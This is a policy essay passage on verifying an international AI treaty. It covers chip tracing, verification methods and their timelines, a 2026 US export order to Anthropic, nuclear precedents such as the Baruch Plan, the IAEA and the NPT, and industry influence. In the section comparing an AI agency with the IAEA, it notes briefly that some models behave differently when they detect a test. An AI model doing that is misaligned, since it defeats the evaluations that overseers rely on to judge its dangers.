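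Controls on new chips should last longer because so few firms can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. If every new chip went into a monitored facility, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty began. That search would still be hard, because many existing chips are difficult to trace. Of about 20 million AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million would remain unaccounted for after further checks.

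Their figure of 10,000 chips rests on a single study of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also don't consider how to punish a state that inspectors catch, a question that Baruch and Gromyko could not agree on.

### Are the inspectors ready?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. The three technical ones are security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three, which rely on people, are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

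Suppose each of the six methods had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation. Together they would expose it 88 per cent of the time. But states could probably evade the three technical methods until researchers have made substantial progress on them. The other three alone would expose it 66 per cent of the time, or less often if a state could frighten its whole workforce into silence.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 hardware controls and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. It cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, or five and a half to eight years in total. By then China may be making its own advanced chips, and control over today's few manufacturers would be less effective.

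Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, agree that most methods need years of research, but they are more hopeful because physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. However, Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will, which sceptics doubt. Better monitoring can itself make leaders more willing to agree, as satellites did in the Cold War missile talks.

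Inspectors also have to work quickly. With 10,000 chips, a banned run of 10²⁵ operations takes 29 days, so inspectors who came every six months could easily miss it. Nuclear inspection has often moved much more slowly. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost 2026) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) board found Iran in breach in June 2025, years after the violations.

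Faster AI progress makes such delays more dangerous. In the earlier example of Fearon's model, an uneven deal held as long as a state could detect and answer a breach within about 3.5 years. If faster progress doubled what a cheat gained each year, that limit would fall to about 1.7 years, and a second doubling would cut it to about ten months. A treaty could therefore become unenforceable even if its inspectors worked as well as before.

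### The order to Anthropic

Private companies build most frontier models, so governments that signed a treaty would need to make those companies comply. An episode in June 2026 gives some evidence that the United States, at least, could do this. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to deny all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, access to two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to ensure compliance. The government lifted the controls on 30 June after the company added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*, and access returned on 1 July.

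According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the order relied on existing export-control rules, including a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, so the government did not need a new law.

So a state can quickly compel its own developers, but that does not show that Washington would use this power to keep a promise to Beijing. The order limited who could use finished models, not what Anthropic could train, and its purpose was to keep the technology from foreigners. Other governments can also easily confirm a public shutdown, but they would struggle to check that a company had stopped a secret training run.

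### Two rivals in place of a hegemon

No government seems ready to lead. Chatham House observes that China is strengthening its own parallel institutions while the United States withdraws from existing ones, and that the European Union has won little lasting support abroad for its approach to AI.

Two rivals have jointly supplied a regime before. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a world without nuclear weapons, but in the 1960s they agreed that other countries should not have any. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a tacit partnership between them to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, which led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. In Snidal's terms, two states were enough to supply the regime because both gained from it.

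Washington and Beijing could similarly work together to keep the most dangerous AI out of the hands of criminals and other states. Even governments that preferred racing each other to mutual restraint might agree to this, since neither would have to slow down. But that also means the agreement would do little about the dangers of the race itself. The number of nuclear warheads in the world likewise kept rising until the mid-1980s.

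The partnership would also be harder to run than the nuclear one. A state can refuse to export a bomb, but once a company publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall it. Both governments would have to restrain companies that gain customers by publishing their models.

### States outside the frontier

A deal between two leaders would leave most of the world with rules it did not write. Ansari reports a distinction between the "Compute South", countries that are less able to shape how AI develops, and the "Compute Desert", countries that have little prospect of using control over computing to influence AI.

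Some proposed controls could deepen this dependence. If chips contained remote off-switches, the few countries that control chip production might be able to disable data centres elsewhere. The IAEA has no such power over nuclear plants. Foreign customers of Anthropic have already seen how suddenly an American order can cut off their access.

The NPT offered states without nuclear weapons peaceful nuclear technology in return for not acquiring them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* considers a similar bargain, in which a "Frontier AI Collaborative" would help underserved countries use advanced systems. The difficulty is that a general-purpose model may be dangerous for the same reasons it is useful. Inspectors can check whether fuel has gone missing from a power reactor, but a model that helps chemists design medicines may also help them design poisons.

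Anger over the NPT has so far changed how states vote more than how they act. The two leading states could plausibly sustain an unfair AI regime in the same way while a violation takes 100,000 chips. If one day it takes only 1,000, many more governments could break the rules, and the regime would depend on compliance by the states that had gained least from it.

### What the companies know

Business interests may have shaped even the Baruch Plan. Oppenheimer's group had wanted the international authority to do all uranium mining and refining. Baruch gave that work back to private industry, and Zaidi and Dafoe suggest he may have done so partly to protect companies' autonomy.

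There is some evidence of successful lobbying on AI. Baker and colleagues cite a 2024 report that technology lobbyists appeared to have reversed a push for regulation in the US Congress by arguing that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. Rost describes complaints that companies had better access than civil society groups when the European Union drew up its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies also write their own safety policies and judge whether they have followed them.

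This evidence shows access and plausible influence, but it does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture, which requires showing that the resulting rules were worse for the public than the ones officials would otherwise have written. The warning about China may be partly right, but it is persuasive only while China is free to race ahead. A treaty that bound both countries would weaken the argument, so companies that dislike regulation have a reason to oppose such a treaty.

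Expertise may give companies more lasting influence than lobbying does. The British government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, but Rost points out that it can't force a company to hand one over. A regulator without that power has to stay on good terms with the firms it examines.

Oppenheimer's group anticipated this problem. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the group wanted the atomic authority to be "in the very forefront of technical competence" because a body that only enforced rules would not recognise new threats. An AI agency could do its own research for the same reason, but it would have to compete with AI companies for staff. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* questions whether it would be worth drawing safety researchers away from the laboratories building the most advanced systems.

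### A nuclear-style agency or a narrow deal

Rost considers the IAEA strong on accountability because its inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of nuclear material. Tests of an AI model are less conclusive. They can reveal a dangerous ability but can't prove that a model has none, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. Supporters of an AI version of the agency can reply that its inspectors would count chips, which are as physical as centrifuges. This answer works as long as the number of chips is a reasonable guide to the danger, but chip counts become a worse guide as training gets cheaper.

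An AI agency would also share the IAEA's political weakness. The IAEA can report a violation, but only the Security Council can impose UN sanctions, and any permanent member can block them. The United States and China, the two states an AI agency would most need to inspect, are both permanent members. Baruch's quarrel over the veto would therefore recur, as would the objection that a vote means little when the offender is a great power.

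The IAEA was founded in 1957 as a more modest second attempt after the Baruch Plan failed. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expects some fragmentation and studies how several overlapping arrangements, rather than one agency, might govern AI.

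Narrow agreements can fail too. The Biological Weapons Convention covered one class of weapon but had no formal inspections. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes how the Soviet Union secretly violated it until defectors exposed the programme.

Chatham House, like Leicht, expects states to act only after a shock. It cites Chernobyl, which led to international norms on nuclear safety, and the 2008 financial crisis, which led to stronger capital requirements for banks. A crisis can overcome vetoes that years of argument could not. But states recovered from both disasters, and they might not recover from losing control of a very capable AI system. They might also disagree about what had gone wrong, or decide that the safest response was to race harder.

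Governments that wait for a crisis will also have to use whatever monitoring exists at the time. Chip meters would take years to develop and deploy, so a treaty signed in the month after a disaster would have to rely on visits, cameras and informers. Governments could develop the meters beforehand without committing to a treaty, and even one that never expects to sign could use them to enforce its own laws and export controls.
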